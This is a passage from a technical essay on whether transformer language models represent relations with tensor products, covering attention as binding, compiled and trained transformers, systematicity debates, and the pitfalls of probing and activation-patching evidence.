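where v̄ is the value the old grid returns for the key k, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the new grid returns Rome alone. The network also learns the keys and values, whereas Smolensky's scheme takes the fillers and roles as given.

### What the softmax and the separate tokens change

Standard language models keep the softmax. In the example, it turns the scores 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is (1.73, 1.54), a blend of Ann and Bob. Multiplying the query vector by 10 gives scores of 10 and 0, and the output is almost exactly Ann. Softmax attention therefore approximates exact retrieval when one score is well above the rest.

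Softmax attention can also retrieve one item almost entirely on its own when there are too many keys for linear unbinding to do so exactly. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). No query has a dot product of 1 with Ann's key and 0 with Cal's, because the two keys are opposites. Without the softmax, the query (1, 0) returns Ann minus Cal. With it, the query (10, 0) gives Ann more than 99.99% of the weight.

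The other difference is that a standard transformer stores each token's key and value as a separate pair, as Schlag and colleagues note. A value is bound to its key because both come from the same token, so the model never has to add the pairs together and risk mixing them up. The equation shows that a head without a softmax computes the same output as a TPR would, but not that the head forms a TPR, since the left-hand side of the equation is an ordinary lookup.

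Nor is a grid inside attention the same as a TPR inside an activation, which is what McCoy and colleagues looked for. A standard transformer could produce one of those too. Suppose that at the period of "Ann is taller than Bob." one head attends to the first name and another to the second. Each head multiplies what it retrieves by its own matrices, so together they add

A · Ann + B · Bob

to the activation. This is a linearly transformed TPR. Its role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its W consists of A and B side by side. The construction needs nothing more than two heads that attend to the right places, though it gives only the least interesting kind of TPR, with a separate slot for each role.

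*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole transformer, treating it as an approximate vector symbolic architecture, a scheme that encodes structures in vectors by binding and adding. In this view, keys are stored roles, values are fillers, and the softmax is a soft form of unbinding. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the activation accumulates many bindings. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

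Every attention head has keys and values, so calling them roles and fillers doesn't by itself distinguish one head from another. Dhayalkar makes the comparison more informative by specifying that it should hold when keys are nearly at right angles, attention focuses on few tokens, and vectors keep a consistent scale. The example of Ann, Bob and Cal suggests that focused attention can partly make up for keys that are not at right angles. Dhayalkar also proposes tests, such as adding artificial bindings to a model's activations and measuring how well a probe recovers the fillers as their number grows. If the view is right, models that do better on such tests should confuse variables less often.

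### A transformer compiled from rules

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built a complete working system. They wrote a symbolic program by hand and used a compiler to turn it into the weights of a modified transformer. The task is to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new symbols. One of their prompts has four parts, which the network reads as a single string:

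- Example question: Q B C V D E
- Example answer: A D E V B C
- New question: Q F G V J K L
- Start of the new answer: A

Q marks the start of a question and A the start of an answer. The example swaps the strings on either side of V, so the right continuation is J K L V F G. The symbols mean nothing, so knowledge of English doesn't help.

The program is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action. Its first rules parse the prompt by giving every token a set of variables. These are some of the results:

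| Position | Symbol | Region | Field | First in its field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | Example question | F2 | Yes |
| 8 | D | Example answer | F2 | Yes |
| 17 | J | New question | F2 | Yes |
| 18 | K | New question | F2 | No |

A field is a slot in the pattern. F2 contains D E in the example and J K L in the new question. The program then writes the answer one symbol at a time:

1. If the latest symbol is the last in its field, find the same field in the example answer and see which field follows it there. Go to the start of that next field in the new question and copy the symbol.
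2. Otherwise, find the latest symbol in the new question and copy the one after it.

In the example answer, F2 follows the marker A, and in the new question F2 starts with J, so the program writes J. It then uses the second rule to add K and L. That completes F2, so the program uses the first rule to find that V comes next, and so on.

The compiler turns each condition into a match between a query and a key, and each action into a value. For the second rule, the query contains the latest symbol, and each token's key contains the symbol before it. The two match at the token whose symbol should come next, and attention copies that symbol.

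Each variable has its own block of numbers in a token's vector, with a single 1 to mark its value. Smolensky and colleagues note that this is a TPR with the variables as roles and their values as fillers. For the token J it is

J ⊗ symbol + new question ⊗ region + F2 ⊗ field + …

Their analysis also covers TPRs that spread each variable over the whole vector, which they consider more likely in a trained model.

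They compared the compiled network with transformers they had trained on about 280,000 prompts of the same type:

| Test prompts | Compiled network | Standard transformer | Small GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 85.7% | 99.97% |
| New symbols in the slots | 100% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Seven symbols in each slot | 100% | 63.4% | 69.1% |
| Seven slots | 100% | 18.3% | 22.5% |

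The "new" symbols had appeared in training, but only in prompts where the task was to repeat a single symbol. The trained networks had evidently learned the patterns only for the symbols they had seen in them. Large pretrained models, which got only a brief instruction, did worse than both trained networks on ordinary prompts. GPT-4, the best pretrained model tested in autumn 2024, got 75% right.

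The comparison doesn't show that the trained networks could have implemented the compiled solution, because the compiled network has a different design. Each layer has one attention head, which attends to exactly one token or none, and no feedforward network. After each layer, an extra step ensures that every variable has only one value. Groups of layers can repeat until nothing changes. The compiled network also passes its full final state on to the next token, while an ordinary language model passes on only the token it outputs and its stored keys and values.

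Smolensky and colleagues state that their work "addresses computability, and not learnability". They say they come close to explaining how such behavior is possible at all for a modestly modified transformer, but they leave open how trained models do it and how training produces the ability. In the appendices to the 2025 version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, they describe the compiled models as an "existence proof" that their framework can be realized.

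Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their programming language is universal, so it can express any computation a computer can perform. It can therefore express all the rival accounts of binding, which weakens any inference from the framework to trained models. The compiled network already combines two of these accounts. Each token's vector is a TPR, but the network relates tokens by finding matching labels, much as in the account based on shared indices. Smolensky and colleagues say that their region labels correspond directly to Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs.

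### A proof that training finds the relation

Building a network by hand doesn't show whether training could produce a similar one. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) address this question in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* for what they call template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders. In the simplest task, strings of the form αα have the label +1 and strings of the form αβ have the label −1. A network might learn from AA, BB, AB and BA, and then have to label CC and CD without having seen C or D. It can succeed only by using the relation between the symbols.

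They prove that a certain kind of transformer learns every task of this type from enough data. For any string that fits one of the templates, including strings of unseen symbols, the error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network, and δ is a small probability of one's choosing. The number ρ measures how varied the examples are. If a template has two placeholders and draws them evenly from 1,000 symbols, each symbol appears in one example out of 500, and ρ is 500. Halving the second term takes four times as much variety, and more examples can't make up for a lack of it.

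The proof depends on which strings the network treats as similar. A transformer can compare the tokens within a string. For CC, the grid of matches between tokens has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and for CD it has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing C and D with two other symbols doesn't change either grid, so CC resembles AA and BB in a way that CD doesn't. A multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention, starts out without this comparison. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that it never learns to handle unseen symbols through standard training, however much data it gets.

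The theorem concerns symbols that never appeared in training, so it doesn't conflict with Li and Webb's finding that their perceptrons developed reusable variables. Li and Webb tested the networks on new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, so the networks had already learned something about every token.

Language models don't meet the theorem's conditions:

- The network has a single layer, and the proof takes its width to infinity. Language models have dozens of layers of limited width.
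- Training changes only the final step that reads out the answer, and every other weight keeps its random starting value. Training a language model changes all of them.
- The output is a number, whereas a language model has to choose a token.
- The data come from a finite set of templates, and no string fits two of them. Ordinary text has no such list, and a few common words recur constantly.

The second condition matters most because if every weight before the final step stays random, the network can't have learned an internal code for relations. It learns to read the answer from random features that happen to preserve the matches between tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees the right behavior without any learned tensor products.

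The third condition matters too, because the result changes when the answer is itself a symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a simple attention-only network fails to learn to copy unseen symbols as its vectors get longer, in the sense that its error on such symbols stops falling at the start of training. This may be related to the failure of Smolensky's trained transformers on new symbols, although those networks were more complex and had seen the symbols in the repetition prompts.

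Adding one trainable number to each head fixes the problem by making it easy for the head to pass on a token's vector unchanged. A similar number in the comparison of queries and keys makes identical tokens easier to detect. On several template tasks, such changes cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found that some heads in ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already resembled the modified ones, and that this model learned to tell ABA from ABB better than one with random starting weights. This suggests that training on text, which the theorem doesn't cover, can produce useful mechanisms for comparing tokens.

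### Three ways to give the same answer

Consider three systems that read one statement about two of 100 people and then answer the question "Who is taller?":

- The first adds Ann ⊗ taller and Bob ⊗ shorter into one grid and unbinds "taller".
- The second leaves each name at its own token, adds a tag for its place in the comparison, and retrieves the name with the tag for "taller".
- The third has memorized the answer for each of the 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible statements.

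All three systems are right every time, and a transformer could implement any of them, so a perfect score can't show which one a model uses. The third system would fail if we added a new person, but the first two would still agree as long as that person had a suitable vector. To tell those two apart, we have to look at what they store and how they respond when it is changed.

This can happen in trained networks, as it did in Li and Webb's small transformers. Exchanging A and B rarely changed the answer when every token had a fixed variable in training, but accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was close to perfect with or without fixed variables.

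The researchers then reversed the assignments, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained with no fixed assignments still answered well, but networks trained with only fixed ones failed. With larger vocabularies, networks passed however they were trained. The reversal therefore exposed a shortcut in some cases, but nobody would have noticed it without a test designed to find it.

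A second task, built to study binding IDs, showed a similar pattern. Each prompt gave two people an attribute each and then named one of them. Exchanging the indices changed the answer every time when no token was tied to a fixed place in training, and 44% of the time when every token was. Both transformers and perceptrons reached 100% in the best conditions, so knowing a network's design isn't enough to tell which mechanism it has.

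### The objection of 1990

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made a similar point against Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They accepted that someone could wire a network so that it can represent "Ann is taller than Bob" if and only if it can represent "Bob is taller than Ann". But someone could equally wire a network to pair the first thought with an unrelated one, or even with *The Last of the Mohicans*. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted a theory that explains why people who can think one of the two thoughts about Ann and Bob can reliably think the other, and a theory that merely permits this pattern doesn't explain it.

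Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that the parts of a tensor product can't cause anything, because only the total is physically present. Writing down "Ann is taller than Bob" involves writing down "Ann", so the name is available to later steps, but the grid with the rows (3, 1) and (4, 3) contains neither Ann's vector nor the vector for "taller".

Kenneth Aizawa, another philosopher, applied the first objection to both sides, notably in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). A symbolic system can have a grammar that allows "Ann is taller than Bob" but forbids "Bob is taller than Ann", so symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity any more than tensor products do. Each theory needs an extra assumption to rule out such cases, and Aizawa found no independent reason for either assumption.

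Smolensky replied to Fodor and McLaughlin in *Constituent Structure and Explanation in an Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic Cognitive Architecture* (1995). He agreed that the parts aren't separate causes, since activations and connections cause everything the network does. But he argued that the parts still explain what it does. If the network's vectors have the form of a TPR and its connections have a matching form, one can derive which function it computes, and that function treats Ann and Bob alike in either role.

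This reply works for a theory that assumes the TPR form from the start, as Smolensky's did. We can't assume that form for a trained network, because we are trying to find out whether its activations have it. Fodor and McLaughlin's demand then becomes the question of whether something in training makes the network develop a general code, or whether such a code is only one of many possible outcomes.

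Boix-Adserà's theorem comes closest to what Fodor and McLaughlin asked for, because it shows that its stated conditions guarantee success on unseen symbols. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that a broader explanation may lie in the training data. General mechanisms appeared reliably in several designs when the data was varied, but often failed to appear when it was narrow. If that also holds for language models, their systematicity comes largely from their training data. Fodor and McLaughlin would probably not have accepted this as an explanation, since they wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture of the mind.

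### From possible to general

The claim that language models reason about relations with tensor products combines five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What it means | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expressible | Some choice of weights would make a transformer do this | A derivation or a compiled network |
| Learnable | Training on realistic data can lead to such weights | A theorem about training, or networks trained from scratch |
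| Encoded | The activations of a particular trained model have this form | A fit that also predicts held-out pairs |
| Used | The model relies on this form to produce its answers | Interventions on its activations |
| General | The same mechanism works across many items, relations and tasks | Tests on new material, inside the model as well as on its answers |

Evidence that a trained model encodes relations as TPRs also supports the claims above it in the table, that transformers can express TPRs and that training can find them. But evidence for those claims doesn't show that a given trained model uses TPRs. The compiled network proves that its modified design can express the solution, yet ordinary transformers trained on the same task learned something much narrower. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction. They cite Smolensky's 1990 paper as evidence that networks can implement symbolic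 properties "at least in principle", but treat the mechanisms of language models as unknown until someone examines them.

Results about what is possible can still refute claims of impossibility. In 1998 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time did not learn abstract relations when trained. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove him right about multi-layer perceptrons and show that the criticism doesn't extend to transformers. The compiled network refutes the stronger claim that no network of this general type could manipulate meaningless symbols reliably. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, as a network that runs a production system does.

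The construction also gives researchers specific predictions to test. The compiled program has 29 rules, and for each one Smolensky and colleagues predict where some head in a trained model should attend and what its input, query, key and value vectors should look like after a linear transformation. That makes 116 predictions about vectors, in addition to those about attention. They propose testing these with DISCOVER, the empirical counterpart of their construction. McCoy and colleagues have since applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS, but they fitted its activations on other tasks, so their results don't test the predictions about queries, keys and values.

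## Do a good fit and a successful edit show that the model uses the structure?

When McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's activations with fitted tensor products, or swapped one product for another, the model usually answered as they predicted. They conclude that the model relies on this structure. But similar evidence has misled researchers before. A classifier can find information that a network doesn't use, and an edit can work through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Most of these warnings concern other methods, and not all of them apply to tensor products.

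### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe's own learning. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probes to predict these labels. ELMo couldn't have used labels invented after its training, so a probe could succeed on this control task only by recognizing each word from its activation and memorizing the word's label.

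Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer hardly helped with the real task but made the probe much better at memorizing. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on real sentence structure and 93.0% on a random version. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes the structure.

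Selectivity has its own weakness. It assumes that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, but memorizing is easier when the activation clearly identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Other tests had suggested that the method learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorization is the best way to solve the control task, whereas real parts of speech depend on context, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A network may therefore encode the information even when selectivity is low, and high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information it encodes.

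Researchers still use random controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses random labels and random directions.

The warning applies directly to tensor product probes. The one that Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained on Othello boards was just as accurate on a random code with no shared parts. The warning applies less to DISCOVER. A probe predicts a label from an activation, while DISCOVER has to reproduce the whole activation from a labeled structure. DISCOVER therefore can't succeed by memorizing labels, but it could succeed if it were flexible enough to fit any set of vectors.

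Renaming the roles at random would not test whether the good fit comes from the formula's flexibility, since each role's vector is learned from scratch. But flexibility alone is an unlikely explanation, because McCoy and colleagues' neighbor and preceding-word schemes had far more roles than the two-way scheme and still fitted worse.

### Edits through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can have exactly the predicted effect without revealing what the model normally does. An edit still seems to be better evidence of use than a good fit, because it changes the model's answer.

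Suppose one component of a model has the activation h₁ = (1, 0) for "Ann is taller than Bob" and h₂ = (−1, 0) for "Bob is taller than Ann". Later layers don't use the first number. A positive second number would push the answer toward Ann and a negative one toward Bob, but the second number is always 0, so this component has no effect on the answer. The model computes the answer elsewhere.

A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, replacing only the part of h₂ that lies along v with the corresponding part of h₁:

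patched activation = h₂ + (v · h₁ − v · h₂)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Ann". It looks as though the diagonal stores who is taller. In fact, v combines two unrelated directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

Neither direction could produce the result alone. The disconnected direction, (1, 0), distinguishes the two sentences but has no effect on later layers, while the dormant direction, (0, 1), can affect later layers but is the same for both sentences.

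Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a real language model completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. In one of the small networks that process each token separately, the method found a single direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this network contributed almost nothing to the answer. These networks are prone to the problem because their last step multiplies the inner activations by a matrix that maps many directions to zero.

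The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact in a model's weights can work even in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so such an edit may create a new route to the answer instead of changing a stored fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the observed illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching altogether. For the same task, they found a direction in the activations passed between layers that does encode the names' positions, and they confirmed it with further experiments. They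 consider illusions less likely in those activations.

McCoy and colleagues also edit the activations that pass between layers. The way they calculate these edits provides a second protection. DISCOVER only minimizes the squared error between fitted and real activations, and they derive the edits from that fit, whereas distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the output.

In the example of the dormant direction, a good fit would reproduce (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the edit that exchanges Ann and Bob would add (2, 0) to h₂. The result is (1, 0), the component's normal activation for the other sentence. The second number stays at 0, so the answer doesn't change. The edit fails, as it should for a component that the model doesn't use. Since the real activations don't vary along a dormant direction, an edit based on an accurate fit doesn't move along it either. The illusion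 that Makelov and colleagues describe is therefore unlikely to explain why constituent surgery succeeds in GPT-OSS.

### Hypotheses too weak to fail

A test can also succeed because the hypothesis rules out little. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then asked whether each layer represented the separate numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

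To test a hypothesis, they ran the model on two problems and copied part of one layer's activations from one run to the other. If that part holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying it from 2 + 3 + 4 into 1 + 1 + 6 should change the answer from 8 to 11, because the model would add 6 to 5 instead of 2.

The separate numbers passed the test up to layer 4, but only the total passed at layer 11. Between those layers, every hypothesis about part of the sum was only partly accurate, and the sum of the first two numbers did best. The total passed perfectly at every layer, even where the model had not yet added anything. The copied part had 256 dimensions, which was evidently enough to hold all three numbers, and copying all three has the same effect on the answer as copying their sum. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a hypothesis with more internal structure explains more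 but can be wrong in more ways.

Another problem with more detailed hypotheses is that several may pass the same test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied whether a network's behavior and internal workings determine a single explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, summarize that study's result: one circuit (a part of a network that produces a behavior) can match several algorithms, and several circuits can match one algorithm. The problem arises whether researchers start from a candidate algorithm or from a circuit. Passing a test therefore supports one algorithm over another only if the other would have failed.

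Replacing all of GPT-OSS's input activations with fitted ones is similar to the test of the total, because it can succeed whenever the fitted vectors contain enough information. The edits are a stricter test because each changes one word or one role and should produce a specific new answer.

Even so, neither experiment identifies the exact roles, because a role scheme can fit a network well even if it includes distinctions the network doesn't make. To find out which distinctions the network makes, McCoy and colleagues would have had to merge roles until the fit got worse. Their edits do show that GPT-OSS makes some of them. If moving an adjective from the object to the subject changes the answer, for example, the model must treat the two positions differently. But the scheme for syllogisms alone has 1,772 roles, and 31 kinds of edit across six tasks can test only a few of the distinctions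 among them.

### When the map is too flexible

Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear map to find the part of an activation that represents a variable. The map rotates the axes so that the variable has coordinates of its own, which the researcher can exchange between two runs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function. They proved that some such map would then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

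- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer gives each input a different activation.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is that the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Every input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input and look up the value of each variable in the algorithm. After the exchange, it can work out the answer that the algorithm requires and return any activation that makes the network give that answer, which makes the match perfect.

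In experiments, this happened even with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. With a flexible map, untrained models with random weights matched this algorithm 100% of the time.

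The test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no alignment for the random version of the 410-million-parameter model, which hadn't learned the task. For the fully trained version, which had learned it, the flexible map still matched the algorithm perfectly on the new names, and a linear map did reasonably well.

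Another experiment used networks whose method the researchers knew. Both networks computed "(a and b) or (b and c)", which always equals "b and (a or c)". The researchers trained one network to represent the intermediate steps of the first formula and the other to represent those of the second. With a linear map, the first network matched the first formula almost perfectly and the second formula about 75% of the time. The second network matched the first formula about 65% of the time. With a flexible map, both networks matched both formulas almost equally well.

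A linear map could therefore distinguish the two methods, although they always give the same answer. But a linear map may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, while a flexible map may perform the algorithm itself instead of detecting it in the network. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

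McCoy and colleagues can reply that W and b are linear in this sense and the same for every input. That is a serious restriction, since some role schemes fail under it. But the formula is linear only after somebody has assigned the roles, and assigning them can take any amount of computation. Suppose a scheme gave each word the role "its place in this exact sentence". No two sentences would share a role, so with long enough vectors the formula could fit any activations. But it would be useless for a new sentence, because it would have no vectors for that sentence's roles.

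Testing the formula on new examples rules out this extreme case. Held-out pairs are a stricter test, because the formula has to combine a word and a role that never occurred together in the fitting data. They serve a similar purpose to the new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, but DISCOVER learns a separate vector for every word, so it can't handle a name it has never encountered. Testing it on new names would require a rule for calculating the filler vector, perhaps from the model's initial vector for the word. A rule that worked for thousands of unfamiliar names would be considerably stronger evidence than a table of fitted vectors.

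On current evidence, the objection about flexible maps is weak where the formula predicts held-out pairs well. It is stronger for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, where the formula did not predict them well.

### Roles that people supply

McCoy and colleagues separate the question of which features a network represents from the question of how it represents them, and they study the second. They therefore chose tasks with well-understood structure, so that they could specify the features in advance. Soulos and colleagues showed with their recurrent network that a computer can also learn the roles, but McCoy and colleagues wrote the role schemes for GPT-OSS themselves.

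A role may have the wrong name. Every input sentence in the language tasks has the basic order of subject, verb and object, as in "The spy helped the poet", where the spy is both the grammatical subject and the person who helps. If GPT-OSS recorded who helps instead of which noun is the subject, a formula with the role "subject" would fit just as well, and moving an adjective from one noun to the other would have the same effect. Passive inputs, such as "The poet was helped by the spy", would distinguish the two possibilities, because their subject is the person who is helped.

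The difference matters for relational reasoning because the present-tense form of a verb depends on its subject, while who owes whom a favor depends on who helped. A model might represent both kinds of role and use them for different tasks. The existing edits show that GPT-OSS responds to some distinction that coincides with the one between subject and object in these sentences.

### Building and reading the vectors

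Even if further experiments identified the exact roles, they wouldn't show what computation the model performs. A fit describes the format of an activation, but not how one part of the network builds it or how another part reads it. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather rather than studying how feathers grow. They leave for future research how networks produce the structure, how later parts of the network process it, and how it develops during training.

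Their largest experiment also bypasses the way GPT-OSS computes these vectors from one layer to the next, because they replaced the activations for the varying part of the input at every layer. The model only had to use the fitted vectors to write the answer, and its success is good evidence that its answers can depend on vectors in this format. But because the researchers changed all the layers at once, the experiment doesn't show which layers matter.

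Two attention heads that each attend to a different name can build a TPR with a separate slot for each role. The roles can also share the heads. Suppose both heads are active at the period of "Ann is taller than Bob." and divide their attention between the names:

| Head | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each head multiplies what it retrieves by its own matrix, A or B, so together they add

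A(0.8 Ann + 0.2 Bob) + B(0.3 Ann + 0.7 Bob)

to the activation. This is exactly the same as

W(Ann ⊗ (0.8, 0.3) + Bob ⊗ (0.2, 0.7))

where W consists of A and B side by side. The role vectors are simply the weights that the heads give to each name. With Ann = (2, 1) and Bob = (1, 3) as before, the grid has the rows (1.8, 1.3) and (1.4, 2.4). The unbinding vector for Ann's role is (1.4, −0.4), and it returns (2, 1), which is Ann.

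The construction is exact only if the weights depend on a name's place in the sentence and not on the name. If the heads gave Ann more weight than Cal in the same place, her role vector would differ from Cal's, and the vector for her part of the sentence would no longer be a product of a name and a shared role. One can test this by changing the names and checking whether the weights stay the same.

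Some of the TPR format might be present before training, because sums of weighted values are part of every transformer's design. A useful control would be to fit a TPR to an untrained copy of a language model and test it on held-out pairs. This would show how much of the format comes from the design and how much the model has learned.

How a later layer reads the products is a separate question. The layer could recover Ann with one matrix that undoes W and unbinds her role, and the same matrix would work for every name. Or the layer could have a separate detector for each pairing of a name and a role, such as "Ann as the taller one" or "Cal as the taller one". Both methods would give the same answers and respond in the same way if a researcher exchanged Ann's product for Cal's, but only the matrix uses the fact that the two products share a role.

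The format can still provide clues about the computation. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six methods sort the list, and the other two count. They made 100 variants of each transformer, with different designs and weights but the same method, and measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's activations into another's. From this they calculated a score that is high when networks with different methods are as similar as networks with the same method. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, although all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

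Different computations can therefore produce different activations even when the answers are the same. The comparison indicates whether two networks are likely to share a method, but it doesn't identify the method. Similarly, finding TPRs in GPT-OSS narrows down which computations the model could be using without identifying the steps.

To identify them, researchers would need an account of the circuit. For a prompt such as "Ann is taller than Bob. The shorter one is", it would have to establish several things:

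- **How the vector arises.** The account would identify the heads that bring the names together and show that their weights depend on each name's place in the relation. Exchanging the weights for Ann and Bob should exchange their roles.
- **How the model reads it.** Some component should respond to W(f ⊗ shorter) in a way that identifies the name f, whatever the name is, and hardly respond to W(f ⊗ taller). Researchers can check this by applying the component's weights to the fitted vectors.
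- **Whether the answer depends on it.** Disabling the component should prevent the model from saying who is shorter but leave it able to list the people mentioned.
- **How far it extends.** The same components should handle names and sentences that the researchers did not use to find them.

Yang and colleagues have done part of this for repeated tokens. They found the heads that the model needs and showed what information those heads carry, but they did not test how the model joins a variable to a token. If a similar search in GPT-OSS found a separate detector for every pair of name and role, GPT-OSS's activations could still have the format of a TPR. But the model would use them as a list of unrelated features, without using the parts that those features share.

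## Does the evidence single out tensor products?

The formula that McCoy and colleagues fit to networks, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, covers more than ordinary tensor products. With the right vectors, it can also reproduce purely additive codes and codes with no reusable parts. A good fit therefore doesn't show which code a network uses. Other observations can narrow the choice, but they depend on how many filler-role pairs one vector holds.

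### What the formula excludes

Once the roles are fixed, each filler-role pair must contribute the same vector whatever else the structure contains. So replacing Ann with Cal as the taller person must change the structure's vector in the same way whether the shorter person is Bob or Dee.

A network that also recorded whether the two people were siblings would break this rule. So would the relational code of Halford and colleagues, which multiplies the two people's vectors together. Replacing Ann with Cal changes that code by taller ⊗ (Cal − Ann) ⊗ Bob, which depends on Bob. The code is still a TPR, but only if "taller than Bob", "taller than Dee" and so on are treated as separate roles.

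The successful fits with simple roles, such as subject and object, suggest that Halford's code isn't the main one in the vectors tested so far. Products of one noun with another could still account for some of the variation that Zhang and McCoy's formula left unexplained in ordinary language models.

### Other ways to combine vectors

Wattenberg and Viégas sort most proposals for representing relations into three groups, based on matrices, outer products and references between tokens.

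In the first group, an ordered pair (x, y) becomes

Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. If A and B are random rotations, they turn the features of x and y into directions nearly at right angles, so a network can read the two items separately. The same method can store a tree. Each parent node is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are its children, which may be parents themselves. The order of the matrices then records the path to each item, because M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁.

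The second group consists of outer products and their compressed versions. Wattenberg and Viégas see an obvious parallel between the matrix method and attention, since both multiply vectors by matrices and add the results. They see no obvious way for standard networks to implement the tensor methods. In 2024 they called the evidence for tensor methods mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had found largely negative results, while early work on recurrent networks by Thomas McCoy's group was more encouraging.

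In the third group, the relation may not be in any single vector. One token can contain a pointer to another token's position, or two tokens can share an identifier, as in the binding-ID account. In BERT, for example, the squared distance between two words' vectors, after a fixed linear transformation, is roughly the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Finding this structure requires comparing tokens.

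### How much the formula covers

The matrix method is a linearly transformed TPR with a separate slot for each role. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major vector symbolic architectures are also special cases of linearly transformed TPRs. A little algebra shows why, and that the formula also covers codes that do not use multiplication for binding.

**Circular convolution.** Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations bind two vectors of n numbers into another vector of n numbers. For vectors of two numbers, the rule is

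f ⊛ r = (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁)

Each result is a sum of entries in the outer product of f and r, so a fixed matrix W can compute it from the grid. If the grid written in a line is (p, q, s, t), W returns (p + t, q + s). As before, let Ann be (2, 1), Bob (1, 3), taller (1, 0) and shorter (1, 1). The grid for "Ann is taller than Bob" is (3, 1, 4, 3), which becomes (6, 5). The grid for the reversed statement is (3, 2, 4, 1), which becomes (4, 6). The same method works for longer vectors of length n, where each result is the sum of n entries of the grid.

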